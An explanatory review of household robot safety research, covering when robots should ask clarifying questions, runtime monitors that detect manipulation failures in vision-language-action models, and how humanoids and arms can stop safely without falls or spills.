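The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39 percent of the instructions, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, held back on only 16.5 percent. The models did worst when several objects fit the description, which is also the most common kind of doubt on a cluttered table. In those cases they held back 2.6 percent of the time on average. GPT-5.4's most common error, with 964 cases, was picking one plausible object without asking. In another 430 cases, it invented an object that the picture didn't support.

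After the researchers told Gemini Robotics ER that holding back was acceptable and gave it examples, the rate at which it held back rose from 18 to 94 percent on a sample of 1,000 instructions. Much of the problem is therefore that nobody had told the models they were allowed to stop. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for restraint, so a robot that refused everything would get a perfect score, and the change may have made the model question clear requests too. The benchmark is also too strict in places. It counts 287 cases against GPT-5.4 because the model proposed to search for the object and then act, which is often sensible in a home.

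People give robots many requests that the robot should ask about before acting. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), researchers showed videos of indoor scenes to 50 people without special training and collected the questions they would ask a robot there. Of the 500 questions the researchers reviewed, about 32 percent could not be answered from what the robot could see.

A fair test has to penalise needless questions as well. *PACT* (2026) proposes dividing a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 90 percent of the time and asks one question at every step scores 0.9 / 2, or 0.45, while one that is right 60 percent of the time and never asks scores 0.60. Ranking the second robot higher may be reasonable for putting away cutlery, but it is a terrible choice if any of the errors involves a hot pan, and a single score doesn't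 show which case applies.

### When a question is worth its cost

A better rule weighs the harm that an answer could prevent against the trouble of asking. The robot should ask when

p × r × H > c

Here p is the probability that the planned action is wrong, H is the harm if it is, r is the share of such errors that an answer would prevent, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure what to do with a chipped mug, and a question costs the owner one minute. If it puts the mug in the wrong cupboard, someone will spend two minutes looking for it. With a reliable answer, r is 1, so asking would save 0.05 × 2 minutes, or six seconds on average, and the robot should just put the mug away. If it is equally sure that the mug is rubbish, a mistake could destroy the owner's keepsake. If she would gladly give ten hours to undo that, asking saves 0.05 × 600 minutes, or half an hour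 on average, and the robot should ask. KnowNo would treat both decisions alike because the probabilities are the same. (With medicine, H is so large that the robot should hardly ever guess.)

Somebody has to supply the numbers for harm, and they are judgements, not measurements. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, makes them explicit. In his scheme, acting on an unsafe instruction costs 20 points, acting on an ambiguous one 5, refusing a clear one 4 and asking a needless question 1. "Unsafe" includes instructions from people who aren't entitled to give them, so the scheme covers permission too. From the full table of costs, he derives that the robot should act only if

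P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(impossible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

If an instruction is 90 percent likely to be clear and 10 percent likely to be ambiguous, the right-hand side is 0.5 and the robot acts. If the 10 percent is instead the chance that the instruction is unsafe, the right-hand side is 1.8 and the robot asks. When the instruction is very probably unsafe or impossible, refusing has a lower expected penalty than asking. An owner or a regulator can change the penalties without retraining anything.

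To estimate these probabilities, CATWAY prompts a language model to classify the instruction ten times and to rate its ambiguity, feasibility and risk. It combines the answers using a formula fitted to 432 household instructions. Derner tested it with three small models from 2026. The average penalty per household instruction was 0.28 points, against 0.57 to 0.83 for asking the model what to do, including the penalties in the prompt, or having it write a plan. CATWAY acted on none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In settings it had not been fitted to, its advantage was clear in only about half the comparisons, though it never did significantly worse. The tests used written instructions without a robot, and Derner settled on the range of designs to compare after seeing some test results, so the figures may somewhat overstate its performance.

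The rule also explains why more questions aren't always better. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a planner that predicts possible answers to a question and estimates how much each would improve its plan. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, its plans satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent while asking about five times as many questions, and a planner that always asked did about 6 points worse than the selective one. Another language model simulated the users, and real people may be less patient and less consistent.

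The same researchers found that a question may be unnecessary if the user can easily correct the result. They showed this only for written answers, but the idea suits many chores. A robot could say "I'm putting the jug in the fridge" and carry on unless someone objects, which demands less attention than a question. This works for actions that are slow and easy to reverse. It would work badly for throwing things away, because an owner in the next room can't object.

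The evidence suggests that makers can't just tell a language model the penalty for asking a question and let it decide when to ask. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested models on robot failures while raising the stated penalty from 1 to 10. A well-judged policy would have stopped asking at a penalty of about 5. The Qwen model asked every time. Another model, Cosmos, asked in 11 to 89 percent of cases depending on the prompt's wording, but the size of the penalty made no difference.

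Letting a model think for longer doesn't reliably help either. Both Yeke and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models were less likely to hold back or to ask when they reasoned more, apparently because they spent the effort on making a plan. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning often led the robot to ask about nearly everything. Using videos of people working in kitchens, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation* that a model can get better at ranking the likely answers without getting better at judging its own confidence. Separate software should therefore decide whether to ask by explicitly comparing the downsides of asking and of acting, using the language model only for the estimates.

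### Interruptions and automatic approval

A question that barely disturbs the owner while she is unpacking the shopping is unwelcome when she is talking about her sister's illness or has just got the toddler to sleep. Most objects on a table can wait, so the robot could start with the plates, whose destination is obvious, and save its questions about everything else for a pause in the conversation. It should interrupt only when waiting is dangerous, for instance because the toddler is reaching for the pill organiser.

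Makers will also feel commercial pressure to have their robots ask fewer questions. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. A robot that asks less will look more capable in a demonstration, and the problems caused by its bad guesses will appear only later, when people use it at home.

Asking too many questions can also be dangerous, because people who have approved 30 sensible suggestions in a row will probably approve the next one without thinking. Ren and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the person answers faithfully, and they acknowledge that they did not model human error. Their system listed the options in order of the model's confidence, so an owner who always chose the first would be returning the robot's best guess. In the office kitchen, that guess was right only 62 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when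 a person answered properly. The robot's records would still show that it had consulted someone each time, even though the questions had not improved its choices.

When people approve automatically, r in the rule for asking is close to zero, so a question prevents almost no harm. Throwing out the chipped mug is still a bad bet, so if the robot can't get a considered answer, it should leave the mug where it is. The robot can also make automatic approval harder by asking "Keep this mug or throw it away?", which requires a choice, instead of "Shall I throw this away?", which is easy to approve without thinking. Varying the order of the options would stop people from always picking the first. The most effective measure is probably to ask less about things that don't matter, so that questions remain unusual enough to notice.

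### Questions an untrained person can answer

A guest can't be expected to know how a robot represents a kitchen, but the usefulness of their answer can depend on that knowledge. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* finds that a single answer raised the models' accuracy to between 70 and 81 percent, but that answers helped much less when people didn't use the robot's vocabulary. The robot should therefore use everyday words to offer choices it can already act on, and check its understanding if the reply doesn't match any of them. For example, "Fridge or sink?" is easier for both the person and the robot than "How should I proceed with the jug?"

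When several similar objects are on the table, the robot has to describe the difference between them. In information theory, a question that cuts four equally likely mugs to two is worth one bit, and one that identifies the mug is worth two. A robot that always chose the question worth the most bits could end up asking which mug is 9 centimetres tall, which is hard to judge by eye. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, therefore also consider how easily people can answer. Their system uses a vision-language model to list the visible features of each candidate, picks a feature that separates them and is easy to judge, and asks a short question about it, repeating the process until one object is left. Two easy questions about colour and position may well take less time than one difficult question, and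 they are less likely to produce a wrong answer.

When a robot asks about something dangerous, it should mention the danger. If it only asks "Which bowl?", a guest won't learn that one of the bowls is metal and may spark in the microwave. If it says "The metal bowl isn't safe in the microwave. Shall I use the plastic one?", the guest has a reason to pay attention, and a careless yes leads to the safe result. The robot should also say what it will do if nobody replies, which should normally be to leave the object alone.

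Finally, the robot has to consider who can hear it. It can ask "Where should this box go?" instead of "Whose antidepressants are these?" and get the same answer without revealing someone's illness to everyone at the table.

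## Noticing failure during a task

A robot can ask where a jug should go, get a clear answer, and still drop it on the way. Many failures begin only after the arm starts moving, for instance when the handle turns in the robot's grip. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot putting dishes into a cabinet, where one slightly poor grasp can end in a dropped dish if nothing detects it. The VLA that moves the arm doesn't report the problem, because it produces the next movement whether or not the last one worked. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) notes that VLAs also have no built-in way to ask a person for help.

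A runtime monitor fills this gap. This software tracks a robot's work and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, so the robot can stop, try something else or call someone. The alarm must come early enough to act on, and false alarms must be rare, because an owner whose robot keeps stopping for no reason will look for a way to turn the alarm off.

### What a monitor reads

Before a VLA outputs a movement, its network represents the scene and the task as long lists of numbers. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these numbers differ between successful and failed runs, in ways that carry over from one task to another. Its monitor, a small network trained on recorded successes and failures, turns the numbers into a single score for the risk of failure.

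Recordings usually have a single label, success or failure, for the whole run, and SAFE applies that label to every moment. If the robot picks up the jug properly but drops it at the counter, the monitor learns to treat the successful pickup as a failure too. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) instead marked by hand the moment when each run went wrong. To save work, their system trains on these marks for only 15 percent of the runs, choosing those where an early version of the monitor is least certain. Park and colleagues use no such marks. They train their monitor to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than the worst moment of a successful one, such as a brief hesitation.

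INSIGHT measures the VLA's uncertainty about its output. Some VLAs produce a movement as a series of tokens, coded pieces that the model picks one at a time from a list. For each token, the system records how widely the model spread its probabilities across the list and how unlikely the chosen token was. It adds two estimates that separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous situation from uncertainty caused by a lack of training. A small network then analyzes how these four numbers change over the movement. The method doesn't suit VLAs that generate movements without tokens.

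A VLA may also contradict itself. In Ma and colleagues' tests, π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, planned 50 small movements at a time, carried out the first five and then planned again. Successive plans therefore overlap, and in a healthy run the overlapping parts roughly agree. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure the gap between them and divide it by the arm's speed, since a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work. They then smooth the result:

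new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest gap

One change of plan barely moves this score, but persistent disagreement pushes it up. The smoothing also delays the alarm.

VLA-FAIL therefore has a second, faster detector, which measures how far the VLA's internal numbers are from their average in the training data, relative to how much they normally vary. It needs no recorded failures and can react to a single unusual reading. But it might also react to something unfamiliar and harmless, such as a new tablecloth, while the robot is clearing the table well.

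The simplest monitors look for a lack of progress. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested one that measures the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre between readings. This catches a robot that is stuck but not one that is moving its arm without making progress. A vision-language model can judge progress more intelligently from camera images, but Park and colleagues' monitor was more accurate than one such model and ran over 2,000 times faster.

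Most of these signals describe what has already happened or what the VLA is doing now. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, add a prediction. Their system, ReAP, compresses the camera image into a short summary, predicts how the planned movement will change that summary, and scores both the present and the predicted one for risk. It doesn't have to generate a picture of the future, so the prediction adds only about 14 milliseconds to a VLA computation that takes 67. It also depends on the specific movement. When the researchers substituted a movement from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76 to about 67 percent. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the failures that a monitor catches and the successful runs that it leaves alone.)

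No single signal catches every failure, because robots fail in different ways. Ma and colleagues found that π0 tended to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp, its relative π0-FAST swung its arm too widely, and a third VLA, OpenVLA, often just stopped. A monitor trained only on plan disagreement and the size of movements did fairly well on π0-FAST but worse than chance on π0, probably because a robot that keeps making the same mistake has very consistent plans. Seligmann and colleagues likewise found that their second detector was better at catching endless retries.

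### From a score to an alarm

A monitor's score rises and falls during a normal task. It might average 0.2 while the robot reaches for the jug and 0.5 as the fingers close, because contact is always a little uncertain. A score of 0.45 would then be alarming during the reach and ordinary during the grasp, so a single cut-off would work badly.

Many monitors therefore use a threshold that changes over time. Engineers set aside some successful runs that the monitor did not learn from, and calculate the average score at each moment. They then add a margin, just wide enough that only a chosen share of successful runs, say 5 percent, would ever cross the line. The alarm sounds at the first moment when

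score ≥ average score at that moment + margin

This is conformal prediction again, applied to a whole curve instead of a list of options. If new runs resemble the old ones, a successful run has at most a 5 percent chance of causing any false alarm during the whole run. The method doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that produced random scores could also meet the 5 percent target, but it would catch only about one failure in twenty.

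A monitor can also miss its false-alarm target badly when conditions change. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a SAFE-style monitor to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, but on tasks they had held back, it raised false alarms in 26.5 percent of successful runs. For a robot that completes 20 tasks a day, that would mean about five false alarms a day instead of one.

Clutter, different lighting, new objects or a reworded instruction can shift the scores. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tried to prepare a monitor for this by training and calibrating it on deliberately altered scenes and instructions. Its results are reported as F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On a real robot running π0, the added training and calibration raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but a rule that predicted failure every time scored 0.73 because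 most of the runs failed. On the same robot running π0-FAST, the improved monitor beat that rule, 0.81 to 0.77.

Household chores cause two other problems for the threshold band. First, the band depends on the same moment in two runs meaning roughly the same thing, but clearing three plates takes far less time than clearing fifteen. Seligmann and colleagues used a constant threshold because the length of one of their tasks varied a lot. Second, some runs that engineers call successful may do damage. In Balaji and colleagues' simulations, nearly every successful opening of the microwave door did some. A band fitted to all of these runs would make the monitor treat wrenching the door as normal, so makers should fit it only to runs that were both successful and harmless.

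### How well the monitors work

Karli and colleagues tested INSIGHT on a robot arm in a toy kitchen, with 160 runs of four tasks such as lifting a carrot and putting corn in a pot. They labelled every step by whether the movement helped the task along. The monitor classified 89 percent of steps correctly and caught 78 percent of the steps where the robot needed help. A version that learned only from the outcome of each run caught 19 percent. When the researchers moved the objects or introduced new ones, the version trained on step labels caught only 43 percent.

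That version typically first called for help around the sixth of 15 steps in a failed run, compared with the eighth for the other version. But it also made about seven calls for every ten successful runs, while the other made about one. An owner would find that many calls exhausting, though the version that made fewer would often call too late.

VLA-FAIL's evaluation is broader, with six real tasks, two VLAs and roughly 80 runs per VLA on each task. Seligmann and colleagues scored it by the share of its alarms that were correct, averaged over strict and loose thresholds. Scores ranged from 63 to 100 percent, depending on the task and the VLA. In a task with cups, the score was 93 percent with one VLA and 63 percent with the other. Warning times varied as much. The alarm came about a tenth of the way through failed runs in a stacking task, but halfway through in the cup task with the lower-scoring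 VLA. These times are also averaged over thresholds, and they count a missed failure as detected at the end of the run. The monitor needs access to the data used to fine-tune the VLA, so an independent laboratory could not easily add it to a company's robot.

ReAP, which needs recorded failures as well as successes, did at least as well as SAFE on balanced accuracy in three real-robot tasks. The two were close on folding cloth (71 percent against 69) and stacking plates (90 against 89), and ReAP was clearly better at picking up cubes (80 against 68). SAFE was slightly ahead on the cloth under a measure that also rewards early warnings. In simulation, ReAP's first alarm came on average about 41 percent of the way through a failed run, again counting missed failures as detected at the end. Liu and colleagues trained and calibrated the real-robot monitor on the same three tasks they tested,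 so these results don't show how it would handle a new chore.

FailureSpot's tests do include new tasks. Ma and colleagues trained the monitors on three simulated tasks and tested them on those three and seven others. The figures below give the chance that a monitor scores a failed run higher than a successful one, so random guessing would give 50 percent. Both monitors use the same type of small network.

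| VLA | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | FailureSpot, familiar tasks | FailureSpot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 78% | 68% | 86% | 82% |
| π0-FAST | 68% | 70% | 91% | 83% |
| OpenVLA | 60% | 55% | 51% | 50% |

Marking when failures begin helped a lot with the first two VLAs, and most of the benefit carried over to new tasks. With the best threshold, FailureSpot's average alarm time on new tasks was earlier than the average time when failures began. But with OpenVLA, FailureSpot was no better than chance at telling failed runs from successful ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because OpenVLA produces one movement at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare.

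Even the better results would mean many unnecessary stops. A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 80 percent could miss one failure in five and interrupt one successful run in five. Whether it is worth having depends on what the robot does when the monitor flags a failure, and how much disruption that causes.

### What an alarm is worth

RESCUE measures this value by replaying the same situation with different responses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran two VLAs through 1,562 simulated episodes, 262 of which failed, and regularly saved the complete state of the robot and its surroundings. They then restarted the simulation from thousands of these saved states, for a total of 128,340 continuations. In each one, the robot either carried on or performed a fixed recovery movement, in which it froze, lowered and released its load if necessary, and backed away before trying again. They counted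 a state as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from there was at least 50 percent.

Many failures could not be rescued. One VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 times in the main test. In only 14 of those runs was there a saved moment from which the robot could have succeeded by carrying on. Including the recovery movement as an option raised this to 34. In the other 32 runs, neither response would have worked at any saved moment. The recovery movement could also make matters worse. When the researchers added noise to the robot's movements, 50 of 51 failed runs contained a recoverable moment if the robot carried on, but only 43 did if it used the recovery movement.

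The chance of rescue usually disappeared early. In cases where carrying on could still succeed, the last chance typically came around step 44 of 220. In cases where the robot later dropped something, it came about 34 steps before the drop. The lack-of-progress monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average. By the time a person could see a problem, it would often have been too late for these two responses, though a better recovery method might have worked.

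The researchers then considered a robot that responds to every alarm by stopping and starting again. They counted each reset as one unit of cost and a typical successful run as a tenth of a unit. In a failed run, an early alarm saves the time that the robot would have wasted. In a successful run, a false alarm causes a reset and another attempt, which might fail as well. The monitor breaks even when the total savings equal the total waste:

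p × S = (1 − p) × f × K

Here p is the share of runs that fail, S is the average saving per failure, f is the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor interrupts, and K is the cost of each interruption. Solving for f gives the highest affordable rate of false alarms:

f = p / (1 − p) × S / K

S is the share of failures detected, multiplied by the time saved on each. K is the time a reset takes, minus the time the interrupted run would still have taken, plus the expected time to complete the task from a fresh start. For OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7 percent of runs failed, so the odds of failure were 0.159. The monitor caught 88 percent of the failures and stopped those runs 87 steps early on average, so S was about 0.08 of a reset. K was about 1.24 resets. The limit is therefore 0.159 × 0.08 / 1.24, or about 1 percent. The other VLA is π0.5, a newer version of π0.

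| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| False alarms a perfect detector could afford | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |
| False alarms this monitor could afford | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| False alarms it actually raised | 7.25% | 7.04% |

The perfect detector in the table recognises every failure at the first step, but it is worth using only if it interrupts no more than about one successful run in thirty. This is because a failed run wastes only about a fifth of a reset, while a false alarm wastes more than a whole one. The limit rises when failures are more frequent, but it is still only about 10 percent in the noisiest condition, where 87 of 150 runs failed, because a fresh attempt would probably fail too.

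The usual measures of accuracy and timing didn't reveal the problem. Across 15 combinations of monitors and test sets, five such measures were favourable in 61 of 75 cases, but none of the combinations had a reliably lower loss than never stopping. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise this loss, five of eight configurations never raised an alarm in the final test. For OpenVLA-OFT, a plain timer that stopped every run at step 168 had a lower loss than the lack-of-progress monitor.

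Part of the reason is that every failed run in the simulator lasted until the time limit, so a score based only on run length could separate failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers looked only at the early part of each run, the lack-of-progress monitor's ranking score fell from 98 to 64 percent. High scores in other simulated tests may depend on the same shortcut.

The conclusion depends only weakly on the assumed penalties. On OpenVLA-OFT, the lack-of-progress monitor still did worse than doing nothing when a successful run counted as half a reset instead of a tenth. The response to an alarm mattered more, because using the recovery movement instead of a full reset cut the extra penalty from alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, no monitor clearly beat doing nothing in the two main tests. The SAFE-style monitor did slightly better than doing nothing in three of six tests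 where the robot failed more often.

### When a failure can hurt someone

RESCUE counts only time and resets. It treats both a dropped towel and a jug that falls on a toddler as failed runs, so its limits don't indicate when a robot should stop to prevent an injury. But its formula can include harm, and an invented example shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose that 10 percent of runs fail, that stopping a failed run early saves 0.3 of a reset, and that a false alarm costs 1.2 resets. The limit is then

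0.1 / 0.9 × 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.028

or about 2.8 percent, similar to the results for a perfect detector. Now suppose that each failure also causes harm as bad as 10 resets, and that a timely stop would prevent it. The saving per failure rises from 0.3 to 10.3. A false alarm also becomes more expensive, because the fresh attempt that follows carries its own risk of harm. Without a monitor, there are 0.1 / 0.9 failures for every completed task, so this adds 0.11 × 10, or about 1.1 resets, and the cost of a false alarm rises to about 2.3. The new limit is

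0.1 / 0.9 × 10.3 / 2.3 = 0.50

or about 50 percent. A robot that interrupted half of its successful runs would be maddening, but in this example it would still be no worse than one without a monitor. The figure is a break-even point, and a monitor that achieved the same protection with fewer alarms would be better.

This calculation assumes that the alarm always comes in time. If it prevents the harm in only one failure out of ten, the average saving is 1.3 resets, while the loss from a false alarm stays at 2.3. The limit then falls to about 6 percent. An early warning is therefore far more valuable when people could be hurt, and a monitor that detects the jug falling offers almost no protection. The example also assumes that stopping is harmless, which isn't always true when a robot is holding a full jug.

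A less disruptive response also raises the limit. In the original example without harm, suppose the robot pauses at an alarm and asks someone to look, which is 0.05 times as burdensome as a reset. If the person always judges correctly, the task continues after a false alarm. The saving per failure falls to 0.25, and the limit becomes 0.1 / 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.05, or about 56 percent. In practice, people may dismiss repeated alarms as carelessly as they approve repeated questions, so the real limit must be much lower.

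A household robot should therefore vary its alarm threshold with the task and its surroundings. When it is folding towels in an empty room, it should stop only on strong evidence and accept the occasional crumpled towel. When it is carrying the jug past the toddler, a much weaker signal should be enough. It can respond to weak signals by slowing down or taking another look, which causes little disruption if the signal is wrong, and save full stops and calls to a person for stronger ones. If it can't tell whether a child is nearby or whether the jug is full, it should use the more cautious threshold.

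Makers would have to decide how heavily to weigh harm, as they do when deciding which questions are worth asking. They would also need to know how often the monitor misses failures in each situation, but they can't yet learn this from published tests. The RESCUE and FailureSpot tests took place entirely in simulation. The real-robot experiments used a few short tasks with objects such as blocks, cups and plates, in laboratories where a dropped cube endangers nobody. These studies define failure by whether the robot completes or advances its task, so their monitors have not learned to detect a dog walking under the arm. The studies also don't show how many false alarms a family would get in an ordinary week.

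Some failures will give no warning. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, because its plans and internal activity both look normal. The same might be true of a robot that smoothly puts the pill organiser within the toddler's reach. Seligmann and colleagues also warn that robots working around people can't rely on the monitor alone for safety, which is another reason for fixed limits on speed and force that apply whether or not an alarm has sounded.

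## Stopping without causing harm

An alarm protects people only if the robot responds to it. The traditional response in machine safety is to cut the power. This works well for a robot vacuum, which comes to rest on the floor. A humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so without power it falls, along with anything it is carrying. A gripper that needs power to hold a jug will drop it. Cutting the robot's power also leaves a pan on the heat.

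*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem in walking robots the fail-passive gap. Most machines are safe once they lose power, and they stay safe without further control. A humanoid is safest standing still, but it needs working motors, sensors and software to do that. If its balancing software fails, the robot may have no safe way to stop.

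### Three types of stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which differ in what happens to the motors' power.

| Stop | What happens | Where it suits a home | Where it could do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0, immediate power cut | The motors lose power at once | A robot vacuum has caught a child's hair | A humanoid is in the middle of a step |
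| Category 1, controlled stop | The motors bring the robot to rest, then lose power | A humanoid with an overheating battery lowers itself to the floor first | The power goes off while the humanoid is still standing |
| Category 2, monitored standstill | The robot stops and keeps its power on | A humanoid holds a full jug while a toddler runs past | The robot is pressing a hot iron onto a shirt |

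After a category 2 stop, safety software checks that the joints stay still. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so an industrial arm may leave its planned path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. A household arm stopped this way while reaching between a jug and a glass could knock one over, even if its planned path was clear.

The sensor maker wenglor's guide, *Stop Category*, rules out category 2 for emergencies and reserves it for changes of operating mode, although it seems the natural choice for a humanoid carrying a full jug. The rule makes sense for a machine that is harmless without power, since a powered motor could start again by mistake. But cutting the power to a standing humanoid is itself dangerous. The robot could instead stand still, put down its load, lower itself to the floor and only then switch off its motors, which would be a category 1 stop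 with a long controlled phase. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their own humanoid's stop to category 1, but leave the classification open because they have not established when its power goes off.

Different parts of a robot may also need different stops. Opentrons' *E-stop* describes a laboratory robot that people can push sideways by hand after an emergency stop, while brakes hold its vertical parts in place. A household robot with legs needs a similar plan. Its legs should keep balancing, and its hand should keep hold of a jug but release a person's fingers. Wheels remove much of the risk of falling, but a wheeled robot may still need power after a stop. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* explains that the company's wheeled robot keeps its motors engaged after a stop so that it doesn't slide down a slope.

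### Stopping distance

A robot keeps moving while it reacts to a danger, and then while it brakes. If it travels at speed v, takes time t to react and slows at a constant rate a, it needs

distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

1X gives NEO's walking speed as 1.4 metres per second. Suppose that it reacts in 0.3 seconds and slows by 2 metres per second every second. These two values are illustrative, not measurements of NEO. The distance is then

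1.4 × 0.3 + 1.4² / (2 × 2) = 0.42 + 0.49 = 0.91 metres

and the stop takes one second in all. That is a plausible figure. Ding and colleagues used a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it, to stop a Unitree G1 humanoid in a small work area. The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to rest after it received the signal, and they put the worst case for the whole response at about 1.1 seconds. They have not yet measured how the stopping distance grows with speed.

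A light curtain reacts in milliseconds because it doesn't have to recognise what crossed it. A robot that waited four seconds for a vision-language model, as CORE did, would walk 5.6 metres before it began to brake. Fast distance sensors should therefore trigger the stop, and the slower model can then identify the obstacle as a toddler or a laundry basket.

The toddler may also be running towards the robot. The industrial rule for placing light curtains assumes that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. Someone moving that fast covers 1.6 metres during the robot's one-second stop, so the two would need to start about 2.5 metres apart. That is a little less than the 3 metres that Brooks recommends, and many kitchens don't have the space.

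Slowing down shortens the stopping distance more than reacting faster does. Halving the reaction time in the example cuts the distance from 0.91 to 0.70 metres, while halving the walking speed cuts it to 0.33. A household robot should therefore walk slowly wherever a child might come round a corner.

Braking harder doesn't always make a robot safer, especially one on two legs. A humanoid with one foot in the air generally can't freeze, because it has to put that foot down in the right place first. Ding and colleagues point out that stopping too abruptly can itself make the robot fall.

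### Stopping with a full jug

A robot's load can also limit how hard it brakes. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) presents an emergency stop for a robot arm carrying an open container of liquid. The software models the sloshing liquid as a pendulum, with the liquid's surface always at right angles to the rod. Twenty times a second, it plans the next two seconds of movement, searching for the fastest stop that keeps the liquid's surface within a chosen angle of the container's normal level. It can tilt the container to follow the liquid.

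The researchers tested this on a real arm carrying a cylinder of water 8 centimetres across. They set the tilt limit at 5 degrees and compared the method with one that also avoided jerky movements but ignored the liquid. In one test, the arm was moving at about half a metre per second and the water was 10 centimetres deep. Without the liquid model, the arm stopped in 0.72 seconds and the water tilted by 21.3 degrees. With the model, it took 0.98 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. Tsai and colleagues, apparently citing an earlier version of the paper, give 0.73 seconds, 22.3 degrees and a spill without the model, and 0.87 seconds and 5.3 degrees with it.

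In a container of that width, a tilt of 21.3 degrees raises the water at the edge by about 16 millimetres, compared with 4 millimetres for 5.3 degrees. If the arm slowed evenly, the gentler stop would carry it only about 6 centimetres further. The gentler stop is better if the jug holds hot tea and there is room to stop, but worse if the extra distance means the jug hits the toddler's head.

A careful stop doesn't always take longer. When the arm was moving in a different direction, both methods stopped it in about 0.7 seconds, and the liquid model reduced the tilt from 8–10 degrees to 5–6. The method also tolerated some error. When the researchers deliberately made the model's pendulum 50 percent too long, the tilt rose to 7.7 degrees, and when they made it 50 percent too short, the arm braked more cautiously than necessary.

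The arm was fixed in place, so these results don't show what would happen on a walking robot, whose body sways as it brakes. The software also assumes that the water is level when the stop begins and that the container has a simple shape. Hynninen and Kyrki acknowledge that mugs are harder to model. They also treat every direction of movement as equally safe, but a robot in a kitchen must not swing the jug towards a child to keep the water level.

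### Whether a humanoid can still stop

A humanoid robot needs a way to predict whether it can stop safely from its current position. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor called PRISM to do this for a G1 robot that picked up an object, carried it across a work area and put it down. They recorded the real robot doing this task, then recreated moments from the recordings in a simulator and triggered an emergency stop from each one. A moment counted as safe if the simulated robot reached a stable standing pose without falling or hitting anything. They trained PRISM on these results, with extra training on the kinds of moments it had predicted wrongly.

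On five recorded runs that it had not been trained on, PRISM correctly identified 94.1 percent of the unsafe moments but also flagged 30.0 percent of the safe ones as dangerous. Since the moments were labeled safe or unsafe using simulated stops, the test doesn't show that the real robot would have stopped successfully.

Most of the danger came while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. In the simulations, its legs were usually steady at these moments, but its arms hit something as they returned to the standard stopping pose. A household robot that stopped this way while leaning over a table could knock a jug onto the floor. It would often do better to leave its arms where they were.

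Increasing the floor's friction in the simulator also made the monitor less reliable, reducing the share of unsafe moments that PRISM caught from 88.8 to 74.7 percent. The robot's feet could no longer slip slightly as it braked, so it tended to tip over them. A robot that walks from smooth tiles onto a rubber mat might have the same problem.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe-Stop, a system that decides whether the robot should try to stay upright. One network estimates the chance that a stop will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to an unavoidable fall. The robot tries to stop only if both estimates have been favourable for five readings in a row, which takes a tenth of a second. Otherwise, its joints go into a damped mode that resists movement, and it sinks to the ground.

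The stopping controller succeeded in 96.4 percent of 179,650 simulated starts taken from recordings of human movement. Its success rate was above 94 percent at speeds below 2 metres per second, but it became much less reliable between 2 and 3 metres per second. NEO, a different robot that may have different limits, normally walks at speeds below that range. 1X lists its top running speed as 6.2 metres per second, but there is no good reason for it to run indoors.

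In a separate simulated test, Safe-Stop approved only 31 of the 797 stops that ended in a fall, but it also rejected 1,491 that would have succeeded. The robot would therefore have ended up on the floor almost three times as often as if it had always tried to stop, though usually by sinking down in a damped mode. Whether this is safer depends on how much less harm a damped fall does, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that their damped mode is basic. It also doesn't account for a toddler standing beside the robot.

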